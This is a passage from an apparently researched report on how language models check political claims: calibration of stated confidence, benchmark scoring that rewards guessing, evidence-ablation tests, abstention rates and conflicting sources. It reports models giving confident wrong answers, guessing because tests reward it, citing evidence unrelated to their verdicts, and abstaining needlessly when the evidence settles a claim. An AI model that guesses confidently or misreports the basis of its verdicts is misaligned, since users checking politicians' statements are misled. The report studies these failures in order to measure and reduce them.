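|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
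| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |

The error is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. Confidence is too high in both groups, so the verifier is overconfident by 14 percentage points on average.

A model can have a low error even when its percentages aren't useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an error of zero. The verifier in the example got 64 verdicts right, so its error would be zero if it stated 64% every time, but a reader would learn nothing about which verdicts to doubt.

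The Brier score also depends on whether right verdicts get higher confidence than wrong ones. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. The verifier in the example scores 0.25, the same as it would get by stating 50% confidence every time.

Both measures depend on the answer key. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found a key that listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, so the correct answer, eight, was marked wrong. Fixing such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Anthropic's Sonnet, and made both look much better calibrated. Political ratings are more open to dispute than tennis records, so a model that confidently answers Mostly True where PolitiFact said True can look overconfident.

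### Why a good average can hide overconfidence on political claims

Suppose a verifier states 90% confidence for each of 100 claims and gets 90 right, so its calibration error is zero. If 80 of the claims are easy and it gets 78 of those right, it gets only 12 of the 20 hard ones right. Its accuracy on the hard claims is then 60%, which is 30 points below its stated confidence. If the hard claims are the political ones, someone checking a politician can't rely on the stated 90%, even though it is accurate on average.

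*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits a model's answer into separate claims and adjusts the confidence in each. Across six models, including GPT-4o, this reduced calibration error on factual questions, but the confidences could still be unreliable when a question contained a false premise. Questions about political rumours often contain one.

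The problem seems to persist in newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) reports that a model states the same confidence whether its answer is right or wrong. On an easy quiz about reading charts, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 were both right 97.1% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and Claude Fable 5 only 89.3%. On harder questions, which required combining facts from financial documents, GPT-5.6-Sol was right 83% of the time when given only the relevant documents and 79% when it had to find them among others.

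Sánchez's document test has only 41 questions, all about finance, but it suggests that models may make more mistakes on political claims that take several steps to check. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-Sol answered every question that needed two linked look-ups and two thirds of those that needed five. Comparing two presidents' records on jobs also takes several steps. If a model's confidence doesn't fall when it is wrong, readers can't use it to spot the added risk of error.

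### Confidence and model size

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) studied confident wording on real claims. The researchers used 5,000 claims from 2009 to 2023, in 47 languages, drawn from 174 fact-checking organisations. Of these, 2,967 were false and 2,033 were true. They left out claims with ratings in between, such as "half true".

The researchers tested nine models, all now old: three sizes of Llama 2, two Mistral models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. None could search the web. Three of the four prompts imitated ordinary users by adding "Is this true?", "Is this false?" or "Is this true or false?" in the claim's own language. The fourth told the model to act as a professional fact-checker and answer in a fixed format. The researchers used only the fourth prompt with o1-preview because of the model's cost.

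Two people sorted each answer to the three everyday prompts into true, false or other. Answers containing "probably" or "possibly" counted as other. Qazi and colleagues then calculated a *certainty rate*, the share of claims that received a definite verdict, and *selective accuracy*, the share of definite verdicts that were right.

The smallest Llama model gave a definite verdict on up to 88% of claims, but only around 60% of those verdicts were right. Calling every claim false would have been right 59% of the time. GPT-4o reached 89% accuracy on its definite verdicts, but it gave them on fewer than 40% of claims. o1-preview balanced coverage and accuracy better, giving definite verdicts on 72% of claims and getting 84% of those right.

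GPT-4 gave definite verdicts on 27% of the Portuguese claims, and 81% of those verdicts were right. The smallest Llama gave definite verdicts on 82% of the claims, and 63% of its verdicts were right. Out of 100 claims, GPT-4 would therefore give about 22 right verdicts and 5 wrong ones, and Llama about 52 right and 30 wrong. Qazi and colleagues worry that organisations with little money will use the small models, which cost under $0.10 per 1,000 claims, compared with $88.75 for o1-preview.

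The researchers liken the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which less competent people overrate themselves and more competent people underrate themselves. The comparison fits the weaker models fairly well, since a model that is right 60% of the time shouldn't sound sure about nearly everything. But the data don't show that stronger models underrate themselves. A certainty rate of 40% means that the model gave a firm verdict on 40% of claims, not that it put its chance of being right at 40%. GPT-4o may have hedged on the claims it would have got wrong, which would be good judgment. To show underconfidence, the researchers would have had to force verdicts on the hedged claims and find that most of those verdicts were right.

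### Measurements from 2026

Models' stated percentages were poorly calibrated in tests that Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, which used models from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The calibration error was 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims and 0.39 for GPT-4o mini on claims that take several steps to check. Combining the label probability with the consistency of the explanations reduced these errors to 0.13 and 0.21, but chatbot users don't see this combined measure.

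A newer model did far better on easier claims. In *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, Yang (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 95 claims about subjects such as science, history, medicine and controversial topics. Its calibration error was 0.022 from memory and 0.010 with web search. But it made only three mistakes from memory and two with search, so it could have achieved calibration errors this low by stating 98% every time. The model was accurate on these claims, but the result hardly tests whether its confidence falls when it is wrong.

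Yang's own system, which could also answer "uncertain", had a higher error of 0.051, partly because Yang counted all six "uncertain" answers as wrong but kept their confidence figures. A cautious answer could therefore look like an overconfident mistake.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to compare the stated confidence of 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than calibrated random guessing would have.

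None of these tests focused on politicians' statements, but Lenz's five-model comparison included political claims. The models were highly confident in about three quarters of all their answers. They disagreed so often that, if each claim has one right label and 90% of the confident answers were right, well over half of the less confident ones must have been wrong.

### Do tests reward guessing?

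*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for confident errors. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI. They start with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model can't work out the way it can learn spelling. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has had only its initial training will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Many local statistics in political speeches probably appear just as rarely in training text.

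A model could still answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models often guess instead because developers choose between versions of a model largely by test scores, and most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. Tests that use PolitiFact's ratings also reward guessing over abstaining.

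OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates this with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini wins, with almost three times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to penalise mistakes. Let a right answer score 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −t ÷ (1 − t), where t is a threshold below 1. If p is the chance that an answer is right, the expected score for answering is

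p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t).

Answering is worthwhile when this is above 0. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which expands to p − pt > t − pt. The pt terms cancel and leave p > t, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points if it answers, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Ordinary accuracy scoring is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

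*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing tests should state the scoring rule in each question. In February 2026, the team tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. One scoring rule was equivalent to 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and minus 3 for a wrong answer. Under that rule, fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right, so all four averaged below zero and would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

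The same experiment shows how accuracy scores discourage caution. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers were inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

### Objections and other causes

The experiment shows that common scoring rules favour guessing, but not that they caused the overconfidence. Testing that would require training similar models under different rules and comparing them. The scoring rules also better explain why models guess instead of abstaining than why they state inflated confidence. A model could guess on every question and state 30% confidence each time without lowering its score, because most tests ignore stated confidence.

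Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. They also warn against using calibration error to measure false answers. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

Training on human approval may also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. After the initial training, developers often have people compare answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model will learn to sound sure whether or not it is right. Results from GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, its probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from scores given to its answers, and matched it less closely afterwards. But that stage can reward correct guesses as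 well as pleasing ones, so either could explain the change. However, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites research in which models trained on human feedback stated percentages that were more reliable than their underlying probabilities. The training may therefore make the underlying probabilities less reliable but leave the stated percentages usable.

Qazi and colleagues chose not to have their models assess their own answers, partly because models are often overconfident when they do. If that is right, asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a weak check.

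Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence percentages in two models to a small set of internal components, and adjusting those components improved calibration substantially. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found an internal signal that tracked accuracy well but had almost no connection to the percentage the model stated. This is encouraging because it suggests that models contain information about their accuracy that their stated percentages don't reflect. *Justified or Just Convincing?* tested average word probabilities, stated scores and the probability of "True", and reached the more pessimistic conclusion that models often can't detect their own errors. The two findings may be compatible, since an internal signal needn't show up in any of those three measures.

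### How one verifier turns ratings into confidences

Some fact-checking systems calculate a confidence for every label. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes the verifier that won the 2025 AVeriTeC competition. It uses Qwen3 14B, an open model that fits on a single graphics card. The model reads ten retrieved passages with their surrounding text, writes up to ten questions and answers about the claim, and rates each of the four AVeriTeC labels from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

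The softmax function converts the ratings into confidences that add up to 100%. In its standard form, it raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each rating, then divides each result by the sum of the results for all four labels. These example ratings are made up.

| Label | Rating | e to the power of the rating | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 5 | 148.4 | 83% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking | 3 | 20.1 | 11% |
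| Not enough evidence | 2 | 7.4 | 4% |
| Supported | 1 | 2.7 | 2% |

The system picks the label with the highest rating, so softmax affects the stated confidence but not the verdict. If the model had rated *refuted* 4 instead of 5, the confidence would have dropped from 83% to 64%. The formula sets the size of that drop without using any record of how often verdicts with such ratings are right. Even if the model rated one label 5 and the others 1, the confidence would be only 95%.

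Ullrich and Drchal do not report checking these confidences against accuracy. The competition didn't require this, because it scored only labels and evidence. The winning system got both right on 33% of claims. A simple check would be to group the 1,000 test claims by confidence and count the correct labels in each group. Without that check, a confidence of 83% shows only that the model rated one label well above the rest.

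## What do models do when the evidence is missing?

A verifier without enough evidence should normally abstain. In practice, models both give firm verdicts that none of their evidence supports and abstain on claims that their evidence would settle.

### Three kinds of missing evidence

Suppose a candidate claims that the mayor met a property developer a week before the city approved the developer's tower. A search may find nothing about the two of them, pages about the tower with no mention of a meeting, or an interview in which the mayor confirms a meeting but doesn't give the date. "Not enough evidence" is a reasonable verdict in all three cases, but models handle some much better than others.

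Models do best when the search finds nothing on the subject. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* tested Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, on 65 claims from FEVER and its sequel that annotators had labeled *not enough info*. For 39 of them, the passages it could search contained nothing on the subject, and the model got only one wrong. For the other 26, the passages included evidence for a closely related claim, and it got 15 wrong. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it got only 14 of the 65 right, and nearly all its errors were firm verdicts of *supported* or *refuted*. The annotators may have missed some evidence, and the researchers didn't check whether the Wikipedia pages justified those verdicts, so the true error rate could be lower.

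A fact-checking system can mistake an irrelevant page for evidence. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which copies of a model quote passages for or against a claim and another copy checks what each quotation establishes. For the claim "Being vegan for a year saves 365 animals", the researchers supplied only passages about other claims. One mentioned a prank website called React 365. The system took this website to be the source of the vegan claim and judged the claim refuted. The quotation was genuine, so a reader who checked only that it existed would have found nothing wrong.

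When evidence settles only part of a claim, someone has to decide whether the rest matters. Another claim in the same study was that two named men had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence confirmed the crime and the sentences but didn't name the men. Qwen 3.5 9B labelled the claim supported and called the missing names "a minor gap". The larger Qwen 3.5 27B abstained because no passage connected those names to the event. The human annotators had chosen *supported*, which seems sensible here. But if someone accuses a named senator of taking a bribe, an article about an unnamed senator doesn't support the accusation, because the senator's identity is central to it.

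### When does a missing record count against a claim?

Suppose someone claims that a US senator told donors at a private dinner that she would abolish the estate tax. If a search finds no report of the remark, that is hardly evidence against the claim, because most remarks at private dinners never reach the press. Now suppose someone claims that she introduced a bill last year to abolish the tax. Congress publishes every bill with its sponsor's name, so if no such bill is listed under hers for that year, the claim is almost certainly false.

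What matters is how likely the search would be to find a record if the claim were true. Call that chance r, and let p be the probability of the claim before the search. If a false claim leaves no record, the probability after an empty search is

p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr).

Suppose both claims start at p = 0.5. For the bill, r might be 0.98, so an empty search lowers the probability that the claim is true to 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or about 2%. For the remark at dinner, r might be 0.1, so an empty search lowers it only to 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47%.

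r also depends on how well the verifier searches. A model may look at the wrong session of Congress, search for "estate tax" when the bill's title calls it the "death tax", or fail to extract the text of a page. An empty result from a chatbot is therefore weaker evidence than one from a person who has read through the register. The chatbot's result should count heavily only if it opened the register itself and the register covers the right dates.

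A verifier also has to distinguish claims that its sources contradict from claims that they don't mention. For *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini write roughly a million encyclopedia articles from memory. GPT-4.1 nano then checked claims from the articles against Wikipedia and found 68.4% supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% impossible to judge from the Wikipedia text. If it had treated missing evidence as refutation, it would have called nearly a third of the claims false.

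The second model probably used *refuted* too often, even though it had a separate label for missing evidence. A human annotator reviewed 99 of its verdicts, 33 for each label, and considered only 24 of the 99 claims refuted, so at least nine of the 33 *refuted* verdicts were wrong in the annotator's view.

### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

A verifier can cite evidence without depending on it. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test for this by taking the cited evidence away and asking again. They call the method Fact-Ablated Evaluation, and it works as follows:

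1. The verifier receives a claim and a set of numbered sentences. It gives a label and lists the sentences that justify it.
2. The researchers delete the sentences it listed.
3. The verifier receives the same claim with the sentences that are left, and answers again.
4. The researchers repeat the deletion and the question until they have done so four times.

For example, a verifier might label "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" as supported and cite the first sentence of the text. If that sentence is removed, the verifier should answer *not enough info*, unless another sentence also supports the claim. But Llama models often kept the old verdict and cited an unrelated sentence or nothing.

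The researchers score every round against the original label. A verifier that depends entirely on its evidence would therefore fall to zero accuracy after the first deletion, and in this test that is the ideal result. If a₀ is the accuracy with all the evidence and a₁ to a₄ are the accuracies after each deletion, the three measures are:

- immediate sensitivity = 1 − a₁ ÷ a₀, the share of the accuracy that disappears after the first deletion
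- end-state retention = 1 − a₄ ÷ a₀, the share that has disappeared after the last one
- ideal offset = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄) ÷ 4, which shows how low accuracy was on average across the four rounds

Deng and colleagues report all three on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher is better for each, despite the names of the last two.

On FEVER, Llama 3.1 8B started with an accuracy of 83.1%. After the first deletion, which removed the sentences it had cited as its reasons, it still gave the original correct verdict on 46.7% of the claims, or 56.2% of its starting accuracy (an immediate sensitivity of 43.8). Its accuracy fell to 26.7% after four deletions (an end-state retention of 67.9) and averaged 37.2% over the four rounds (an ideal offset of 62.8).

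The other models did better, though none came close to the ideal after one deletion. The last two rows are versions of Llama 3.1 8B that the researchers trained further. The accuracies after deletion follow from the published measures.

| Verifier, tested on FEVER | Accuracy with evidence | After first deletion | After fourth deletion | Immediate sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87.2% | 39.3% | 19.0% | 54.9 |
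| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8% | 20.1% | 1.3% | 75.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 83.2% | 27.5% | 3.8% | 67.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 43.8 |
| Llama, ordinary fine-tuning | 96.2% | 85.8% | 85.6% | 10.8 |
| Llama, trained with and without evidence | 95.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 99.1 |

When the models changed their answers, they mostly switched to *not enough info*. They switched between supported and refuted at most 3% of the time, so the drops in accuracy don't come from random guessing.

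### Training with and without the evidence

*Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on examples of one task. Ordinary fine-tuning used FEVER claims, paired with text that contained the evidence, to train Llama to produce the right label and cite the right sentences. This raised its accuracy from 83.1% to 96.2%, but afterward, removing the evidence barely changed the model's answers.

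The alternative, which Deng and colleagues call Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning, or REAL, uses each claim twice. One copy comes with the full text, and the target is the correct label with its evidence. The other comes with the same text minus the evidence, and the target is *not enough info* with no evidence cited. Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

L = −log P(correct label and evidence, given the full text) − log P(*not enough info*, given the text without the evidence)

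Each penalty is close to zero when the model gives the target answer a probability near 1, and grows as that probability falls. The model can't keep both penalties low by remembering the answer to the claim, because the claim is the same in both copies.

The method needs a reliable way to remove all the evidence. FEVER's annotators marked enough sentences to settle each claim, but they may not have marked every sentence that could settle it. If one of these stays in the text, training penalises the model for a correct verdict. The researchers had three other models look for more evidence, and added any sentence that at least two of them picked to the marked evidence. Without this step, sensitivity stayed high, but the model got worse at finding evidence. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, the share of answers with the right label and at least one right evidence sentence fell from 85%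 to 67%.

The behaviour carried over to subjects outside the training data. Immediate sensitivity was 92.2 on SciFact, 92.6 on claims about COVID-19 and 95.6 on claims about climate change. But on the climate claims, REAL's accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 84.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. The text for those claims consists of isolated sentences from several articles, and a model trained to abstain when the evidence is unclear may have abstained too often. Every abstention counted as an error, because the researchers left out all claims whose correct label was *not enough info*.

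Leaving out those claims also makes the comparison with ordinary fine-tuning less fair. The ordinary training data had no examples in which abstaining was right, so the model may have learned to stop using that label. A better comparison would have included FEVER's own *not enough info* claims in that data. The result still shows that training only on answerable claims is a bad idea, but it doesn't show that REAL's paired examples are the only way to fix the problem.

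### How accuracy hides the problem

The two trained versions of Llama differ by half a percentage point when the evidence is present and by 85 points after the first deletion. A normal accuracy test measures only the first difference. It gives a verdict the same credit whether the model based it on the evidence, remembered it from training or guessed it from the wording of the claim. If the test has no claims that call for abstention, a model that never abstains loses no points. Even when there are such claims, most scoring rules give a model little reason to abstain, as the previous section explained.

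A verifier that scores 96% on well-known facts from Wikipedia could do much worse on a politician's new statement about last month's budget and cite its evidence just as confidently.

It is less certain how much of the persistence comes from memory. Llama's first answers cited about 69% of the sentences that FEVER's annotators had marked as evidence, so some real evidence probably remained after the first deletion. A model can therefore score low on sensitivity because it cited the wrong sentences, not because it ignored the right ones. Wrong citations don't explain the result for ordinary fine-tuning, where the model cited 85% of the marked sentences and still kept nearly all its accuracy through four rounds of deletion.

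Wording is another possible explanation. Saju and colleagues cite research in which models trained on FEVER learned to use a claim's phrasing. They also found that GPT-4o was 80% accurate on claims made after its training data ended and 73% accurate on earlier ones. Most of the later claims can't have been in that data, and Saju and colleagues suspect that models partly judge claims by how plausible or formal they sound. The later claims may also have been easier or concerned older events.

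Deng and colleagues examined the models' internal states for signs that they were relying on memory. As they deleted evidence, Llama's internal state generally moved towards the state it had when it received the claim alone. This is only weak support for their explanation, because a text with its evidence removed is more like no text at all, so we would expect the internal states to become more similar even if the model weren't relying on memory.

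The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and none of the four datasets is specifically about politics. Pavlíček and colleagues ran a related test on newer models with 300 real claims from AVeriTeC. They first supplied the annotated evidence mixed with passages about other claims, then only the passages about other claims. Without the annotated evidence, Qwen 3.5 9B gave a firm verdict on 43 claims, down from 203, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 21, down from 146. Both responded much more strongly than Llama did. The newer models may be better at detecting missing evidence, but passages about other claims are also easier to dismiss than the rest of the original text, which Deng and colleagues left in place and which was about the same subject and could still contain evidence.

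### Is it wrong to use background knowledge?

Checking a claim always requires some knowledge that isn't in the evidence. If an article reports that a minister gave a speech in Lyon, a verifier may use the fact that Lyon is in France to confirm that she spoke in France. Fact-Ablated Evaluation counts every correctly recalled fact as a failure, which is too strict if the goal is only a correct answer.

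Verdicts given without the annotated evidence can also be right fairly often. In the test by Pavlíček and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 9B gave 43 firm verdicts in this condition, and 27 of them (63%) matched the reference label, compared with 75% when it had the evidence. For the 27B model, 17 of 21 matched (81%), the same rate as with the evidence. The numbers are small, and some of the passages about other claims may have been relevant by chance. Still, the larger model seems to have given firm verdicts mostly when it had good reason to.

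The main problem is that the verdict can mislead readers about its basis. A model can correctly call a claim true from memory, but "supported" means that particular evidence backs the claim. If the model labels a claim supported and cites a sentence that played no part in its answer, readers can't use the citation to check the real reason for the verdict, even when the claim is true.

Answering from memory is also riskier in politics than in most subjects, because office holders, laws and unemployment rates change. A remembered figure may have been right when the model was trained but wrong by the day of the speech, and a citation can make it look current. A verdict from memory does much less harm if it is clearly labelled as one.

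### How often do models abstain?

In an appendix, DeVerna and colleagues report that 15 models, when given summaries of PolitiFact articles found by a search, rated about 90% of claims and answered "not enough information" on the rest. The models gave that answer nearly twice as often on claims rated Pants on Fire. The search was less likely to find the right summary for those claims, so the models may have been responding partly to the missing information.

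To measure whether the abstentions were justified, the researchers counted a claim as having enough information if its own summary was among those retrieved, which was true of about 97% of claims. If a model abstains on 9% of claims and only 3% lack their summary, at most a third of its abstentions can be justified. The measured share, called precision, was low, so most of the abstentions must have come when the model already had PolitiFact's ruling on the claim.

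Recall was low too, so models often gave a rating when the right summary was missing. The prompt had told them to choose "not enough information" if the summaries weren't relevant. Some of these ratings may still have been correct, since a model could remember the claim or work out the answer from a summary of a similar one. There were also few such cases, but the result suggests that giving models this option doesn't ensure they use it when they should.

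Models usually abstain more when they receive no evidence, but their rates vary widely. Saju and colleagues recorded abstention rates of 43% for GPT-4o, 37% for Mixtral, 26% for Llama 3.1 70B, 17% for GPT-3.5 and 10% for Llama 3.1 8B. Yang describes abstention as a trade-off in which a model answers fewer claims to make fewer mistakes on those it does answer. Despite abstaining so often, Mixtral was right on only 53% of the claims it answered, barely better than a coin toss, so a high abstention rate doesn't show that a model's remaining answers are reliable.

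More capable models aren't necessarily better at handling missing evidence. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tests models on questions that have no direct answer, and a model passes if it admits that it doesn't know or points out what is wrong with the question. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), making models larger helped little on this test, and extra training in reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. The same paper cites research in which models filled in facts that the user had left out and answered anyway 41% of the time. A chatbot asked whether "unemployment has doubled", without a country or a date, could easily assume both and answer. This research used general questions rather than fact-checks, and models from 2025 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for fact-checks or newer models.

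### Abstaining when the evidence is there

A model can lose more correct verdicts by being too cautious than by not being cautious enough. Pavlíček and colleagues used 300 claims: 105 supported, 105 refuted, 45 with conflicting evidence and 45 without enough evidence. An ideal verifier would therefore give a firm verdict, meaning anything other than *not enough evidence*, on 255 of them. The table shows what four open models did when given the annotated evidence.

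| Model | Firm verdicts | Share of them right | Right on the 45 claims without enough evidence | Right on all 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 203 | 75% | 33 | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 146 | 81% | 38 | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 159 | 76% | 36 | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 79 | 72% | 42 | 99 |

The smallest model got the most claims right, mainly because it gave verdicts on more of them. Qwen 3.5 27B's verdicts were slightly more reliable, but it abstained on 151 claims, including 59 of the 105 that the evidence supported. Nemotron was right most often when evidence was missing, but it abstained on almost three quarters of all claims, whether or not the evidence was there.

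Larger models may not always be more hesitant. The researchers developed their prompt with the 9B model. The prompt asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the larger models may have taken this more literally. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. In earlier research on question answering, which Pavlíček and colleagues cite, large models tended to answer when they should have abstained, and small ones sometimes abstained when they had enough information to answer.

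*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* similarly compares ten open models on 215 claims whose correct label was supported or refuted. The models abstained on between 8% and 38% of them. At least seven of the ten abstained on each of 26 claims, which may mean that those claims were hard or that their evidence was incomplete. The researchers hadn't checked whether the evidence was complete.

In the study's main experiment, Qwen 3.5 9B had all the annotated evidence for 33 supported or refuted claims that still received a final verdict of *not enough info*. The model itself had abstained on 15 of them. In some cases it did not take a simple step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. In four others, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fabricated news site, and the model's stated reason for abstaining was that this didn't show whether the event had happened. That is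 strictly correct, but a major public event would leave many records, so the lack of any report outside a satirical site counts heavily against the claim.

On the other 18 claims, the model had given a firm verdict and an automatic check replaced it with *not enough info*. One check looked for words such as "said" or "declared", which suggest that a claim is about somebody's words, and then tested whether the evidence established who had spoken and when. It wrongly treated "states" as a verb in "35% of revenue goes to states", a claim about Nigeria. Across all the test claims, this check withheld ten verdicts, seven of which were right.

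Pavlíček and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone claimed that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP and the evidence gave figures of 10%, 10.9% and 8.2%. Three of the models refuted the claim when asked directly. The system that quotes and checks passages abstained in all six versions tested. In at least one version, every model involved agreed that the figures contradicted the claim, but a rule blocked the verdict because the figures covered 2017 to 2020 and the claim didn't mention a period.

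## What do models do when sources conflict?

A conflict between sources matters to a fact-checker only when the sources support different verdicts. The sources on tourism in Kenya gave different figures, but all of them contradicted the claim. Even when sources support different verdicts, *supported* or *refuted* is often the right answer, because there may be a good reason to prefer one source.

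### Which verdict does each kind of conflict call for?

Sources may conflict because they measure different things. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) quotes a claim that Ohio has 7.2% unemployment, but over 10% if you include people who have stopped looking for work. Both figures could be right. If the speaker names the measure, the verifier should use it and answer *supported* or *refuted*. If the speaker says only that unemployment is 10%, one common measure contradicts the claim and another supports it, so *conflicting evidence* is a reasonable verdict.

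If one source is out of date, the verifier should use the figure that was current when the speaker made the claim, which usually removes the conflict.

One source may be wrong. Suppose a blog reports that a bill passed by 60 votes to 40, but the official record shows 52 to 48. The verifier should follow the record, because answering *conflicting evidence* would give the blog's mistake as much weight as the record.

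Experts may also disagree. Economists have published careful studies with opposite findings on whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, so an unqualified claim that it does or doesn't should be rated *conflicting evidence*. A claim that economists disagree about it would be *supported*.

The first AVeriTeC system could have labeled all of these cases *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking* under its fixed rule for mixed evidence. Telling the cases apart requires working out what each source measured, when, and how its author could know.

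### Morgan Griffith's claim about emissions

On November 2, 2020, Morgan Griffith, a Republican congressman from Virginia, claimed that the US had succeeded in reducing greenhouse emissions in previous years. AVeriTeC labels the claim *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking*, based on three answers that its annotators found:

- Gross US greenhouse gas emissions were 7,371 million metric tons in 2007.
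- They were 6,472.3 million metric tons in 2017.
- Carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, after three years of decline.

Emissions therefore fell by 12% between 2007 and 2017. Even if emissions of all greenhouse gases had risen by 3.4% in 2018, they would have totaled about 6,692 million metric tons, still 9% below 2007. The sources are consistent, since they cover different periods and the last one covers only carbon dioxide. The argument for the label must be that Griffith left out the recent rise. *Supported* would also be defensible, because Griffith didn't claim that emissions had fallen every year.

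*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the label mixes two decisions, whether the sources conflict and whether the speaker cherrypicked evidence. Sources on the minimum wage conflict even when a politician describes the dispute fairly. A politician can also pick a flattering start year from a single official series that nobody disputes. Comparing sources can reveal a dispute, but it won't necessarily reveal what an accurate claim leaves out. A verifier's score on this label doesn't show which of the two decisions it handles badly.

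### AVeriTeC scores by label

The table shows AVeriTeC scores by the claims' correct label. The score is the share of claims with both the right verdict and adequate evidence. The 2024 figures come from Schlichtkrull and colleagues, and the 2025 figures come from *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025).

| System | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence/cherrypicking |
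|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: TUDA_MAI (first) | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2024: Dunamu-ml (fourth) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 2024: SynApSe (seventh) | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| 2024: average, including baseline | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2025: CTU AIC (first) | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2025: HUMANE (second) | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2025: average | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

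The lower scores in 2025 may reflect changes to the competition rather than worse verifiers. That year the organisers changed how they judged evidence and allowed only open models that could run on one modest graphics card in about a minute per claim. The 2024 winner used GPT-4o, and that year's document collection accidentally included fact-checkers' own articles about some of the claims. Within each year, though, scores differ greatly between labels. The 2025 test set had only about 17 claims labelled *conflicting evidence/cherrypicking*, so the winner's score of 0.06 on that label amounts to one claim.

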